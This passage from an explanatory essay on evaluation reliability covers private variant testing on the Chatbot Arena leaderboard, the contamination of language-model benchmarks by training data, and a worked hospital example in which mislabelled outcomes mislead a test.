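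A ranking can stay reliable after a good deal of reuse of the held-out data if all competitors reuse it equally, but it is much less reliable if some get more tries than others.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. New requests arrive all the time, so developers can't train on the exact test in advance.

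But some developers could test several versions privately and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

They report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. By its own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and the bias disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

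Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring variant benefits from this kind of error. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points on average. Arena's figure of 11 would follow from errors half as large, so the two sides may mostly disagree about how many votes each variant gets before the developer chooses.

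Votes cast after a developer chooses a variant are held-out data. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* began to mark a model's score as provisional when its developer had tested more than 10 variants, until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. If the final score pools old and new votes, some bias will remain. An 11-point bias on 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after another 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, but Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and shares the results only with the developer.

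Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and some of the gain from testing different variants is real. Fresh votes will confirm that voters prefer the chosen variant, but can't show that they prefer it for the right reasons. In April 2025 the site's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). New voters would presumably have liked that model as much as the earlier ones did.

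### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks for language models are fixed lists of questions, and developers train their models on much of the public internet. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it nearly inevitable that published questions end up in the training data. Contamination can do more damage than reuse. The coin-toss analyst needed 400 scores to gain 6 points, whereas anyone who has seen the labels can get all 10,000 right on the first attempt.

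*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. The adjusted scores are probably too low for the models with the most leaks, because they might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

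Developers can try to remove benchmark questions from the data before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports searching the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matched a benchmark question, then deleting documents with enough overlap. It reports little contamination but acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

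Other benchmarks keep their questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, publishes its leaderboard and a few examples but not its test set, on the grounds that contamination can sometimes be detected later but never undone. However, outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes. Keeping the questions private also doesn't prevent reuse of the test set, since the random-guess attack needs only the scores. A private benchmark that accepts unlimited submissions would benefit from something like the Ladder.

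Secrecy may also be temporary. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a benchmark whose makers kept it off the public web until its formal release, and warns that a test no model has been trained on may be partly contaminated a few months later.

The remaining option is to replace the questions. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how MMLU, the dominant general test through 2023, no longer distinguished between the best models once they consistently scored above 90 per cent. Harder tests followed, along with LiveBench, which adds new problems every month, making each update a new version of the test.

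### A mislabelled outcome

All of these methods protect the sample. None of them checks whether the labels record the right thing.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict death from any cause within thirty days, but its records include only deaths in the hospital. Patients who go home or to a hospice and die there appear as survivors. Of 1,000 test patients, 100 die within thirty days, 30 of them after leaving. The analysts compare two formulas, each of which flags 200 patients:

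| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital that it flagged (of 70) | 49 | 45 |
| Deaths after discharge that it flagged (of 30) | 6 | 21 |
| Hit rate in the records | 70% | 64% |
| True hit rate | 55% | 66% |

Formula A meets the board's 70 per cent threshold and Formula B doesn't, although B would identify 11 more of the patients who die. The analysts handled the split correctly, since they fixed both formulas beforehand and used the test set once. Another 1,000 patients from the same records would give roughly the same result, and 100,000 would give it more precisely. Agreement between the training, validation and test scores normally reassures people, but here it would only show that all three sets have the same mistake.

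Fitting the weights to these records makes the problem worse. If patients who go to a hospice often have low lactate and advanced cancer, the formula will treat that combination as a sign of survival.

To find the error, the hospital needs information from outside its own records. It could check a random 200 of the 930 recorded survivors against a national death register, and should expect to find about six who died within the thirty days. At that rate, the hospital's records would be missing nearly 30 deaths among all 930, compared with the 70 they include.
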